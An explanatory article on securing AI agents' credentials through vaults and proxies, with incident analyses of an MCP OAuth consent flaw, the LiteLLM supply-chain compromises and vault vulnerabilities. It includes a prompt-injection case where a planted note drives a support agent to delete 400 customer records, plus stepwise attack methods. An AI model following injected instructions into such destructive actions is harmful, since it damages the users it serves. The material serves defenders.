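Kenney and colleagues did not verify how the vault encrypts its secrets, whether it keeps customers' data separate or whether its audit log is complete. They also did not try to hijack a model. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection benchmark against a vault.

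### A hijacked agent doesn't need the key

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault. Each score is the threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
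| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connection with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

The vendor's own staff assigned these ratings by expert judgment, not measurement, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that the risk has halved. The ranking is more credible than the numbers because it follows from how the proxy works. The proxy reduces the number of places where a key can be found but does not change what the service lets the key do, so excessive permissions remain almost as dangerous as before.

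Suppose the support agent's job is to summarise complaints, but the administrator gave its connection a key that can also edit and delete customer records. An attacker files a complaint containing a fake note from the legal department. According to the note, 400 listed customers have asked the company to erase their data, and the agent should erase it before writing its summary.

The agent sends `DELETE /customers/4471`, again with no credential. The connection is active and the destination is correct, so the proxy adds the key. The key is genuine and permits deletion, so the service deletes the record. The agent deletes 399 more records in the same way. Neither the agent nor the attacker has seen the key, and the logs show only authorised calls by the support agent. Revoking the key afterwards does not restore the records.

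A read-only key would have prevented the loss. A proxy rule that blocked deletions or held them for a person's approval would have prevented it too. Kenney and colleagues recommend both kinds of control, with separate identities for reading and writing.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, defines a hijacked agent this way, as one that acts outside its task because of something it reads, although the account permits each step. In one example, a user asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A, and a poisoned log leads the agent to read files from project B. The operating system may record nothing unusual, because the user belongs to both projects and the computer has no record of the task, which covered only project A.

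In *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of identity standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung call a valid credential "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for authentic agency. A valid credential does not prove that the agent is serving its principal, the person or organisation whose authority it carries. A prompt injection changes what the agent is trying to do but not the token, its signature or the model, so every check on those still passes. Proof of possession doesn't help, because the legitimate agent is sending the request. Secure hardware can confirm that the approved program is running, but that is still true after an injection.

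Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering alone will not close this gap, and they doubt that cryptography can ever prove an agent's intent. They may be right, but a service can refuse a deletion without knowing the agent's intent. A rule about actions is enough when the task never requires the harmful action, but it is much less useful when the harmful action resembles ordinary work. If the support agent may issue refunds, an attacker can ask for one, and a rule can limit the amount but cannot determine whether the customer deserves it.

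*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a proxy that enforces such rules. It can restrict a connection to one type of request, one host and one path, and check the structure of the data sent. A support agent limited to `GET` requests for customer records could not delete any of them, even if its key permitted deletion.

In tests of CapSeal, agents were prompted to reveal a web service's key. The two comparison systems, which gave the agent the key directly, leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. The agents were also prompted to use credentials for unauthorised requests, but no such request succeeded under any of the three systems. The experiment therefore supports hiding the key, but it does not show that CapSeal's extra rules prevent misuse. The proxy added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request on a local machine.

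### When the vault itself fails

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats, but none is a compromise of the vault. A proxy that serves many agents needs a store for all their secrets, and companies often use dedicated products for this, such as HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur. In August 2025, Cyata, a security company that sells identity controls for AI agents, published nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in Conjur.

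The Conjur flaws were worse because an attacker needed no credentials to begin. Conjur lets programs on AWS, Amazon's cloud, log in without a stored password. The program sends Conjur a signed request, and Conjur has AWS verify the signature. Porat (2025) showed in *Exploiting a full chain of trust flaws* that the sender could influence which server Conjur contacted for this check. An attacker could direct Conjur to their own server, which would then confirm any identity they claimed.

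Other missing checks let Porat go from that false identity to running code on the Conjur server. The attack required no password, token or AWS account, only that the customer had enabled AWS logins. Like someone who controls a proxy, a successful attacker would have access to every secret in the store.

Porat reported the first flaw to CyberArk on 23 May 2025 and the full attack six days later. The company told customers about the patches and disclosed the flaws on 15 July. Beardmore (2025) wrote for CyberArk, in *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security*, that the company knew of no attacks using the flaws. *CyberArk and HashiCorp Flaws Enable Remote Vault Takeover Without Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2025) lists the fixed versions as 1.22.1 of the open-source edition and 13.5.1 and 13.6.1 of the commercial one.

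That headline fits Conjur better than HashiCorp Vault. The most serious Vault flaw also let an attacker run code on the server, but only if they already had a powerful account. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025), the attacker needed permission to change audit log settings at the top level of the system, and the server had to have a plugin folder. Cyata rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates it Important rather than Critical because of the account it requires.

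Several of the other flaws could help an outsider obtain such an account. Cyata found ways to discover valid usernames, to keep guessing passwords after Vault should have locked the account and, under certain settings, to bypass the second login factor. Another flaw let an administrator gain unrestricted root permissions, which Vault administrators are not supposed to have.

Cyata combined these into three routes to running code, all of which pass through an administrator's account. Cyata describes the first route, which starts with password guessing, as difficult. The second depends on particular login settings, and the third requires the private key of a certificate that Vault already trusts.

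HashiCorp fixed the code execution flaw in version 1.20.1 by preventing Vault from writing audit logs to the plugin folder and by disabling a logging option by default. According to The Hacker News, 1.20.2 is the first release in that series to fix the whole set of flaws. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Vault Dedicated, was not vulnerable to the code execution flaw, because it gives customers only some administrative functions.

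Cyata found the flaws by reading the source code for several weeks. They were logic errors, such as two parts of the program treating the same name differently. Cyata says one had been in Vault for more than eight years and another for nine. Wilhelm (2020), of Google's security research team Project Zero, had earlier found two ways to bypass Vault's logins for programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

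### One store or many copies

Keeping all secrets in one vault makes leaks rarer but larger. A company with 200 keys in scattered files, each with a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, should expect about ten leaks a year and is almost certain to have at least one. If it moves all the keys into a vault with a 1% annual chance of complete compromise, the expected number of leaked keys falls to two a year. But on average, all 200 would leak at once in one year out of 100, and none would leak in the other 99.

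These figures are invented, and the real chances are unknown. They also leave out ways in which losing every key at once is worse than 200 separate losses. A thief with every key can combine them, for instance by requesting a payment in one system and approving it in another. Cyata notes that an attacker running code on a HashiCorp Vault server could destroy the key that decrypts the store. The owner would then lose access to every secret, and the attacker could demand a ransom.

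Hosted platforms have already faced the risk of storing many secrets in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised those affected to replace them. Kenney and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret, but users still had to treat their keys as compromised. Attackers can also reach a proxy's secrets by putting malicious code in its software, as the LiteLLM compromise shows.

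Still, the evidence on scattered keys favours a vault for most organisations. Owners are slow to revoke leaked keys, partly because several systems may depend on each one, whereas a vault records which agents use each key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an organisation can cut off one agent by cancelling that agent's reference to a credential, without replacing the credential. A flaw in the vault can also be fixed with one update, as CyberArk's customers could do, but the owner of a key copied into 50 code repositories can't delete the copies.

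Giving each team or customer its own vault limits the damage in the worst case, as separate proxies do, provided no single administrator account opens them all. Cyata recommends restricting which machines can reach the vault over the network, which would have kept most outsiders from attempting the Conjur attack. It also recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, although an attacker inside a vault that issues tokens can keep requesting new ones until defenders intervene.

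Jin and colleagues call their proxy a high-value target and suggest running it in secure hardware that shields its memory from the rest of the machine. That would protect the keys from an intruder who controls the operating system. It would not have fixed Conjur's flawed login check, because the hardware would have run the same code.

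## A proxy tricked into granting access: the MCP consent flaw

An attacker can also get access through a proxy without breaking into it or hijacking the agent. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same underlying problem in a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write any file in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

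In the MCP consent flaw, the confused deputy is a proxy that obtains tokens for users. The attacker only needs a user to click a link and does not need prompt injection.

### One client ID for many programs

Before a program can ask for access through OAuth, it normally registers with the identity server. It provides a return address, where the server sends a code after the user approves, and receives a client ID. Many services require a developer to register each program by hand. That doesn't suit MCP clients, the parts of agent programs that connect to tool servers, because users connect them to servers their developers have never heard of. MCP clients are therefore built to register automatically. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 identity server endpoints it tested (4%) supported automatic registration.

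An MCP proxy connects MCP clients to an outside service. Its operator registers the proxy with the service once, by hand, and the proxy then accepts automatic registrations from any number of MCP clients. It acts as an identity server for those clients and issues its own codes and tokens. The outside service interacts only with the proxy, which has one fixed client ID.

### How the approval screen disappears

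*Security Best Practices*, the Model Context Protocol's official guidance for developers, describes the attack in eight steps. Suppose Dana's accounting service offers its tools through such a proxy.

1. Dana connects her invoice agent through the proxy. The accounting service asks for her approval, and she gives it. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
2. The service sets a cookie in her browser to record that she approved the proxy's client ID. The cookie doesn't identify the invoice agent, because the service has only dealt with the proxy.
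3. An attacker registers a new program with the proxy, with a return address on the attacker's own server. The proxy does not check who is registering or restrict the address.
4. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts a login for the new program. She clicks it, and the proxy sends her browser on to the accounting service. The proxy should first have asked whether she approves this particular program.
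5. The service finds its cookie and skips the approval screen. It cannot check which program is asking, because every request carries the same client ID.
6. The service returns a code to the proxy, which issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address. The proxy doesn't check that Dana's browser has just approved the program receiving the code.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token. The proxy does not notice that the user never agreed to this exchange.
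8. The attacker calls the accounting service through the proxy as Dana.

MCP requires PKCE, a safeguard against stolen codes. A program commits to a secret when it starts a login and must reveal the secret to redeem the code. PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker's program started the login and knows the secret. Proof of possession wouldn't help either, because the proxy would bind the new token to a key that the attacker supplied.

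### Where each defence breaks the sequence

MCP requires the proxy to record which client IDs each user has approved and to check that record before sending the browser to the outside service. This stops the attack at step 4, provided Dana refuses when the proxy asks her to approve the unfamiliar program. The proxy's consent page must show the program's name, the permissions it requests and its return address. The address is especially useful because a program that registers itself can give any name.

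At step 4, the proxy must also check that the return address in each request exactly matches the registered one. Without this check, an attacker could send Dana a link with her invoice agent's client ID and a different return address. The proxy would find her earlier approval and send the code to the attacker. The check would not stop the attack above, because the attacker registered the malicious address.

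Even with both checks in place, the attacker can approve the malicious program personally. The attacker starts a login and accepts the proxy's consent page, so the proxy records consent for that login. The attacker then copies the address the proxy sends the browser to next, and sends it to Dana as a link. The link takes her straight to step 5, past the proxy's consent page, and the accounting service remembers her earlier approval.

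The defence is a random value, called state, that ties each response to its request. After the user approves, the proxy stores the value in that browser's session and includes it in the request to the outside service, which returns it with the code. At step 6, the proxy compares the returned value with the one in the browser's session. Dana's browser doesn't have the attacker's session, so the proxy refuses to issue a code. The proxy must not set this session before the user approves, because a link could then give Dana's browser a valid session without her consent. Each value should work once and expire within minutes.

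Obsidian found the attacker-approves variant in the MCP server of Square, a payments company. One click by a user who had previously connected to the server could expose transaction history and bank account details. Obsidian demonstrated the attack but reported no thefts from merchants. Square responded by restricting the return addresses that new programs could register, which counters step 3. But the restriction did not apply to programs already registered, so the attack still worked through them.

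Obsidian showed that an attacker who hijacks a subdomain could also pass the state check by planting their own session cookie in a victim's browser. It tested this on Wix's MCP server with a simulated hijack of a Wix subdomain. MCP now requires proxies that track consent with cookies to give those cookies a name prefix that prevents other subdomains from setting them.

### Two fixes in FastMCP

FastMCP, an open-source Python library for building MCP servers, had both forms of the flaw. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) lists every version before 2.13.0 as vulnerable and rates the flaw's severity 8 out of 10. Miggo, a security company, traces the flaw to a function that sent users to the outside service without checking whether they had consented to the program making the request. Version 2.13.0 added a consent screen.

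That left the route in which the attacker approves the program. GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026), an advisory published on 31 March for CVE-2026-27124, describes an attacker who accepts the new consent screen and sends the next link to a victim. The tester confirmed the attack only with GitHub logins, but the code had the same gap for any service that skips repeat approvals. The advisory attributes the flaw to FastMCP's handling of the response. Skipping the screen for a program the user has already approved is normal practice.

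Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw. According to FastMCP's *OAuth Proxy*, the library now sets a signed cookie when the user approves, and rejects a response that arrives in a browser without the matching cookie.

FastMCP also describes an attack that passes this check. A user connects to a malicious MCP server, which sends the user's browser to a legitimate proxy's login page. The same browser completes the whole process, so it has the right cookies. The user sees nothing unusual if the proxy silently accepts an earlier approval, but if the proxy shows its consent page, the user can notice that the page names a different server from the one they meant to connect to.

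FastMCP therefore shows the page on every login by default. Operators can set it to remember approvals instead, and FastMCP 3.3.0, released in May 2026, added a guard for that setting. The guard relies on the browser reporting that the request came from another site, and FastMCP warns that an attacker may be able to avoid that report.

### What changed in the specification

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the rules developed up to November 2025. The table adds the current revision, from July 2026.

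| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Made OAuth 2.1 the framework for connections over HTTP and recommended automatic registration |
| June 2025 | Required servers to check a token's audience and clients to name the server they want a token for |
| November 2025 | Preferred metadata documents to automatic registration |
| July 2026 | Deprecated automatic registration and required a defence against mix-up attacks |

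Obsidian reported its findings to vendors in July and August 2025, and MCP added explicit guidance on the consent flaw that November. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) now requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for each automatically registered program. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the July changes to lessons from confused deputy and audience failures.

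With a metadata document, a program uses a web address as its client ID and publishes its name and return addresses there. The consent page can then show a domain that the proxy has verified, but the proxy still has to ask the user because an attacker can publish a document on their own domain. When Obsidian tested 78 MCP identity servers, only three supported these documents. Deprecating automatic registration doesn't protect users of proxies that still support it.

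### How common the weaknesses are

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. Of these, 3,233 (40.6%) let anyone use their tools without a credential, so an attacker could use them without exploiting a consent flaw. Another 2,428 used OAuth. The researchers could test 119 of these from start to finish, and every one had at least one authentication flaw.

In 114 of the 119 servers, an anonymous program could register any return address, as the attacker does at step 3. Twenty-eight servers didn't properly check the return address in a request against the registered one, and 15 of those accepted an entirely different domain. The researchers also report a "consent page bypass" in 72 servers (60.5%), but this means that those servers didn't show the user the return address, so the figure doesn't measure how many skipped consent.

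The study does not report how many servers had the complete MCP consent flaw, but at least 76 of the 119 met two of its conditions. Of the 119, 114 accepted arbitrary return addresses and 81 connected to an outside service on the user's behalf, so at least 76 must have done both. Whether an attacker could exploit those servers depends on whether the outside service remembers approvals and whether the MCP server asks for its own.

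The sample also includes only servers that supported automatic registration, and it excludes 316 that had strict company access controls. The rates therefore describe relatively open servers and probably overstate the problem for company systems.

### Cross-app attacks on integration platforms

A related confusion affects integration platforms such as Microsoft Power Automate and Amazon Alexa, which hold tokens for many apps and use those apps on the user's behalf. The MCP flaw involves many programs sharing one client ID at an outside service, whereas an integration platform is a single program that deals with many apps' identity servers. An attacker may run one of those servers.

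Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (2025), show how a malicious app can steal access to an honest one. Suppose Dana has linked her file storage to a platform and now links the attacker's app:

1. The platform sends her browser to the malicious app's login page with a state value.
2. The malicious app redirects the browser to the file storage service's login page and keeps the same value.
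3. The storage service recognises the platform, skips the approval screen and returns a code for Dana's files.
4. The platform confirms that the state value belongs to Dana's browser. It then looks up the app it started with and sends the code to the malicious app to redeem.
5. The attacker uses the stolen code to link Dana's files to their own account on the platform.

The state check works as designed, because Dana's browser did start this login. But the platform doesn't check whether the app that issued the code is the one it originally contacted. Luo and colleagues recommend giving each app a unique return address and checking that the app identified by that address matches the one recorded under the state value.

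The researchers tested 18 platforms and found that 11 were vulnerable to this attack. Another five were vulnerable to the reverse, in which a malicious app links the attacker's account to the victim's platform account, so the victim's data goes to the attacker. Only Zapier and IFTTT had adequate checks. On nine platforms, one click could be enough. The flaw in Power Automate could expose Outlook email and secrets stored in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researchers worked with the affected companies on fixes.

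The group later studied connectors, which link AI agents and other software to outside accounts. In *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 40 vendors vulnerable to an attack much like the one on FastMCP. An attacker starts connecting a service to their own account, then sends a victim the link to complete the process. If the victim completes it, the attacker's account gains access to the victim's account on that service. The remedy is to check, when the response arrives, that the user finishing the process is the one who started it.

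Eight providers of agent infrastructure also had flaws that let attacks cross from one customer to another. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, all customers shared one return address. An attacker could open their own customer account and add a malicious connector, without needing to get an app into a public marketplace. Amazon fixed this by giving each connector a unique return address and checking it.

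### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

A developer can simplify a proxy by making it forward whatever token the client sends. This is called token passthrough. MCP forbids it and requires the proxy to use a separate token for the outside service.

Suppose the invoice agent sends the proxy a token whose audience is the accounting service. A proxy that checks the audience would reject it, but one that skips the check may accept an accounting token stolen from another program, letting the thief extract data through the proxy.

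Passthrough also makes the logs misleading. The proxy may not be able to read a token that another server issued, so it cannot tell which client is calling. The accounting service's log may attribute the request to the identity in the token and not record the proxy that sent it. An investigator could then blame the wrong program or miss the proxy.

Obsidian found token passthrough in an unnamed company's MCP server that also lacked consent checks. The token contained the victim's username and access key, so an attacker who obtained it could bypass the MCP server and call the company's service directly. If the server had used a separate token, the attacker could have used only the tools the server offered.

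FastMCP gives each client its own token, whose serial number points to the outside service's token in encrypted storage. Operators who supply their own storage have to add encryption themselves, or the outside service's tokens will be stored in plain text. For calls to a further service, FastMCP's documentation recommends token exchange, in which the proxy trades one token for another with the right audience. Issuing new tokens helps only if the audience is correct. GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes a flaw in which FastMCP ignored the server a client had named and issued the token for a general address, so a token obtained for one MCP server could work at another.

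## A proxy taken over through its software: the LiteLLM compromise

An attacker can take over a proxy by putting malicious code into its software and waiting for the owner to install it. Attackers did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source package that many organisations use as an LLM gateway.

An LLM gateway is a proxy between a company's applications and language model providers. The administrator gives the gateway a key for each provider, and the gateway issues each user or agent a separate key that works only at the gateway. When an agent sends a request, the gateway checks the agent's key and budget, attaches the provider's key, forwards the request and returns the model's reply. The administrator can cut off one agent without changing the provider's key. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that a gateway puts the most valuable keys of a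 company's AI systems in one place.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication, so an attacker could get in without any malicious package.

LiteLLM also works as a library that lets a program call many models in the same way, so developers install it on machines that don't run a gateway, such as laptops and build servers.

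### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. On 19 March, attackers redirected version labels in Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

LiteLLM's developers ran the Trivy scanner in the automated pipeline that tested and published their package. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in that pipeline. It did not pin Trivy to one exact version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held fixed publishing credentials. One of these was for the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which Python users download packages. The malicious scanner could read this credential, and the attackers used it to publish to PyPI.

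On 24 March, they uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the gateway's server file. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that this code ran only when a program imported the package. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM.

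The code searched the machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the code tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a backdoor on each machine.

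The March attack did not affect users of the gateway's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image used packages pinned to specific versions and did not rely on the malicious ones. The malicious code could still reach gateways whose owners had installed LiteLLM from PyPI.

LiteLLM's developers say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer figure fits the number of downloads better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but LiteLLM's normal rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week amounts to at most about 79,000 in 40 minutes, and many of those request an older version.

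### October: a malicious release from the official pipeline

LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their pipeline. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia describes isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, and signatures on Docker images. The new pipeline also used Trusted Publishing, obtaining a short-lived token for each PyPI release instead of storing a permanent one.

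On 21 October, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a leak on 27 May. A configuration file in a public repository contained the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The team quickly removed the file and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but did not revoke the master key.

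The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes. The company had given them one from the account that owned its GitHub organisation and had not narrowed the token's scope. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied this token. GitHub normally asks owners to authenticate again before sensitive changes, but not when they use this kind of token.

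The attacker used the token to run build jobs that extracted more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. Approval rules blocked that change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable them.

A release normally also needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes more often. The attacker could therefore start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another.

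This time the malicious code also reached the gateway's official Docker images. PyPI offered the compromised version for 1 hour 44 minutes, and the Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer. Some of the images carried labels such as "latest", which many installations follow automatically. Cornelißen reports that the code also took provider keys from the gateway's database and requested the temporary credentials that a cloud service gives to each machine.

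### Downloads and confirmed thefts

The number of downloads does not equal the number of victims, because one build server can download the same package many times a day, and some of the machines may have held no useful secrets.

FutureSearch, which runs an AI research service, has described a March attack on one of its own machines. An engineer's code editor started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM without pinning a version. FutureSearch's timeline shows that the machine downloaded version 1.82.8 six minutes after its upload. *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, also from FutureSearch, emphasises that the attack needed no prompt injection. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes overwhelmed the laptop. The engineer restarted the laptop before the malware had finished installing its backdoor. The company reports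 minimal damage and no leak of user data.

The attackers also used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the problem and make 70 private repositories public, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Closing the report made it harder for users to find information that day.

In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, describes an analysis with the same total that starts with the Trivy compromise five days earlier. Some of those organisations may therefore have been exposed through Trivy without ever installing the malicious LiteLLM. The total also counts exposure, which does not show that anyone used the credentials.

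The evidence of theft is better for October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

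### Why encryption and signatures did not help

The encrypted connection ends at the gateway, as it does at any proxy, so malicious code inside the gateway can read the user's request and the provider's key in plain text. In March, LiteLLM reported a bug that exposed the same material without an attacker, because under one configuration the gateway copied users' authorisation headers, including any keys in them, into its logs.

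A signature doesn't protect a token from theft, because a copy carries the same valid signature. Proof of possession doesn't help either, because the malicious code can use the gateway's private key.

Signed software has a similar limit. LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images so that users could check that they came from its pipeline. The October images did come from that pipeline, so they would have passed this check. The company has since moved to keyless signing, which leaves no stored signing key to steal, but this would not have stopped an attacker who could make the pipeline sign a release.

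### A gateway with five provider keys and 200 users

Suppose a company's gateway connects 200 users to five model providers, each of which lets the company spend up to $1,000 an hour. Malicious code starts running in the gateway at noon. The company removes it at 2 p.m. but takes three days from the start of the attack to replace its provider keys.

The table compares permanent provider keys with tokens that the gateway fetches every ten minutes.

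| | Permanent keys | Ten-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Code copies the credentials once | 72 hours of use, up to $360,000 | 10 minutes of use, up to $833 |
| Code keeps copying until 2 p.m. | 72 hours of use, up to $360,000 | 2 hours 10 minutes of use, up to $10,833 |
| Prompts and replies exposed while the code runs | All traffic from up to 200 users | All traffic from up to 200 users |

With permanent keys, the attacker can leave at once and use the five copies from another computer. The largest possible bill is 5 × $1,000 × 72, or $360,000. If the credentials are ten-minute tokens instead, the attacker has to keep collecting new ones. A token fetched just before the company removes the code still works until 2:10 p.m., when it expires even if nobody revokes it.

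That advantage depends on how the gateway identifies itself when it requests a token. If it uses a permanent secret stored in a file, the attacker can copy the secret and request tokens from elsewhere for as long as the secret remains valid. A private key that cannot leave its hardware prevents this. The temporary credentials that a cloud gives to a machine offer weaker protection, because the October malware collected those too, and an attacker could use them elsewhere until they expired.

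Short credential lifetimes don't protect the 200 users while the intruder remains in the gateway. The malicious code can read their prompts, which may contain customer records or source code, and collect the gateway keys they send. Those keys work only at the gateway, but the company still has to replace them if they are permanent.

The code can also change the model's replies. If Dana's invoice agent gets its instructions from a model through this gateway, the attacker can replace a reply with an instruction to create a false invoice. The agent then uses her accounting token, which the gateway never held. An attacker who controls an LLM gateway can therefore indirectly use every tool its agents can reach. Only limits on the agents' permissions, or checks at the services they call, would contain the attack.

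A company whose model providers accept only fixed keys can at least set a low spending limit on each one.

### Which defences would have worked

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions on users' machines | Prevented theft | Prevented theft |
| Publishing without long-lived secrets | Would probably have prevented the malicious upload | Was in place and failed |
| Separate processes for secrets | Would have prevented the upload if used in the pipeline | Would have reduced theft from gateways |
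| Restricted outbound traffic | Would have blocked the route the malware used | Would have blocked the route the malware used |
| Full rotation | Reduced harm after the theft | Would have prevented the attack if completed in May |

Pinning protected users who had already pinned LiteLLM to a clean version and did not upgrade during the attack. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and so took the newest version. It recommends a lock file that records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each package, so an altered file fails the check. A version label is weaker because attackers can move it to malicious code, as they did with Trivy's labels.

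Pinning only postpones the danger if the owner later upgrades without checking, so PyPI also suggests a cooldown, such as refusing any package less than three days old. That would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were gone within three hours. But waiting can also delay security fixes. In March, LiteLLM's developers advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, and they later disclosed a flaw in the gateway's key check that affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Users who stayed on 1.82.6 were safe from the malware but exposed to that flaw. Some update tools avoid this delay by exempting security fixes from the cooldown.

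Trusted Publishing would have left no permanent PyPI token for the malicious scanner to copy in March. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the makers of a competing package, argues that it also prevents a compromised developer account from publishing malware. The October attack is a counterexample, because the attacker used stolen accounts to redirect the pipeline and let it publish. A narrower GitHub token for the agents would have helped more. The agents needed to propose changes, and the approval rules worked until the attacker used the owner's power to turn them off.

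Separating processes would have kept the March scanner away from the publishing token. On a gateway, a small separate program can hold the provider keys and attach them to requests, much as a credential vault does for an agent. Malware in the gateway then has no keys to copy, although it can still send requests through that program. This protection fails if the two programs share a Python installation, because version 1.82.8 ran in every Python program that used the installation it was in.

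Restricting outbound traffic works well for a gateway, which needs to contact only its providers and a few internal systems. In both attacks, the malware sent the stolen data to an outside domain that such a gateway would have had no reason to contact. A rule allowing only approved destinations would have stopped the transfer, even with the malware running. The rule is harder to apply on a developer's laptop, which needs access to much of the internet. It also would not stop malware that sent data to an attacker's account at an approved provider.

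Rotation, or replacing every credential that the affected machine could reach, cannot undo a theft. In October it had to be fast because the attacker was testing stolen credentials the same day. The owner should revoke the old credentials immediately but put new ones only on a clean machine, because a backdoor can remain after the owner removes the package and steal the replacements.

Rotating credentials would have prevented the October attack only if it had included the master key in the configuration file. Deleting that file in May did not disable the key, and revoking that one key would have kept the attacker out. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers began revoking every token for every internal system and vendor platform, including those they did not believe the attacker could have reached.

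## Outsiders using an agent's access: the Salesloft Drift and Binance thefts

LiteLLM's users ran their own gateways and held their own keys. When a company buys an agent as an online service, the vendor holds the tokens, and a thief who breaks into the vendor may reach every customer's data. In August 2025, thieves did this to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. They copied Drift's tokens and called the customers' systems directly, so they didn't need to trick or control the agent.

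In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On the way to its wallets, they used one of the company's AI tools to get into two engineers' computers.

### How Drift came to hold its customers' tokens

Companies use Drift to chat with customers and keep track of those conversations. According to The Record, they typically connect it to Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer data.

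An administrator makes that connection through OAuth by logging in to Salesforce and approving Drift's access. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token, which Drift stores so it can work at any hour without the administrator. Hundreds of companies did this, so Drift held tokens for hundreds of Salesforce accounts.

Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, protects only the administrator's login. Salesforce doesn't require a code for later requests or when Drift renews an expired token, so someone who copies these tokens can use them without one. Requiring a code on every request would have stopped the thieves, but also Drift, which works unattended.

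### From a GitHub account to Salesforce records

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An attacker uses Salesloft's GitHub account and explores the Salesloft and Drift systems |
| Not public | The attacker enters Drift's account on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 August | The earliest known thefts of Salesforce data begin |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
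| 18 August | The thefts continue until at least this date |
| 19 August | Salesloft confirms the breach |
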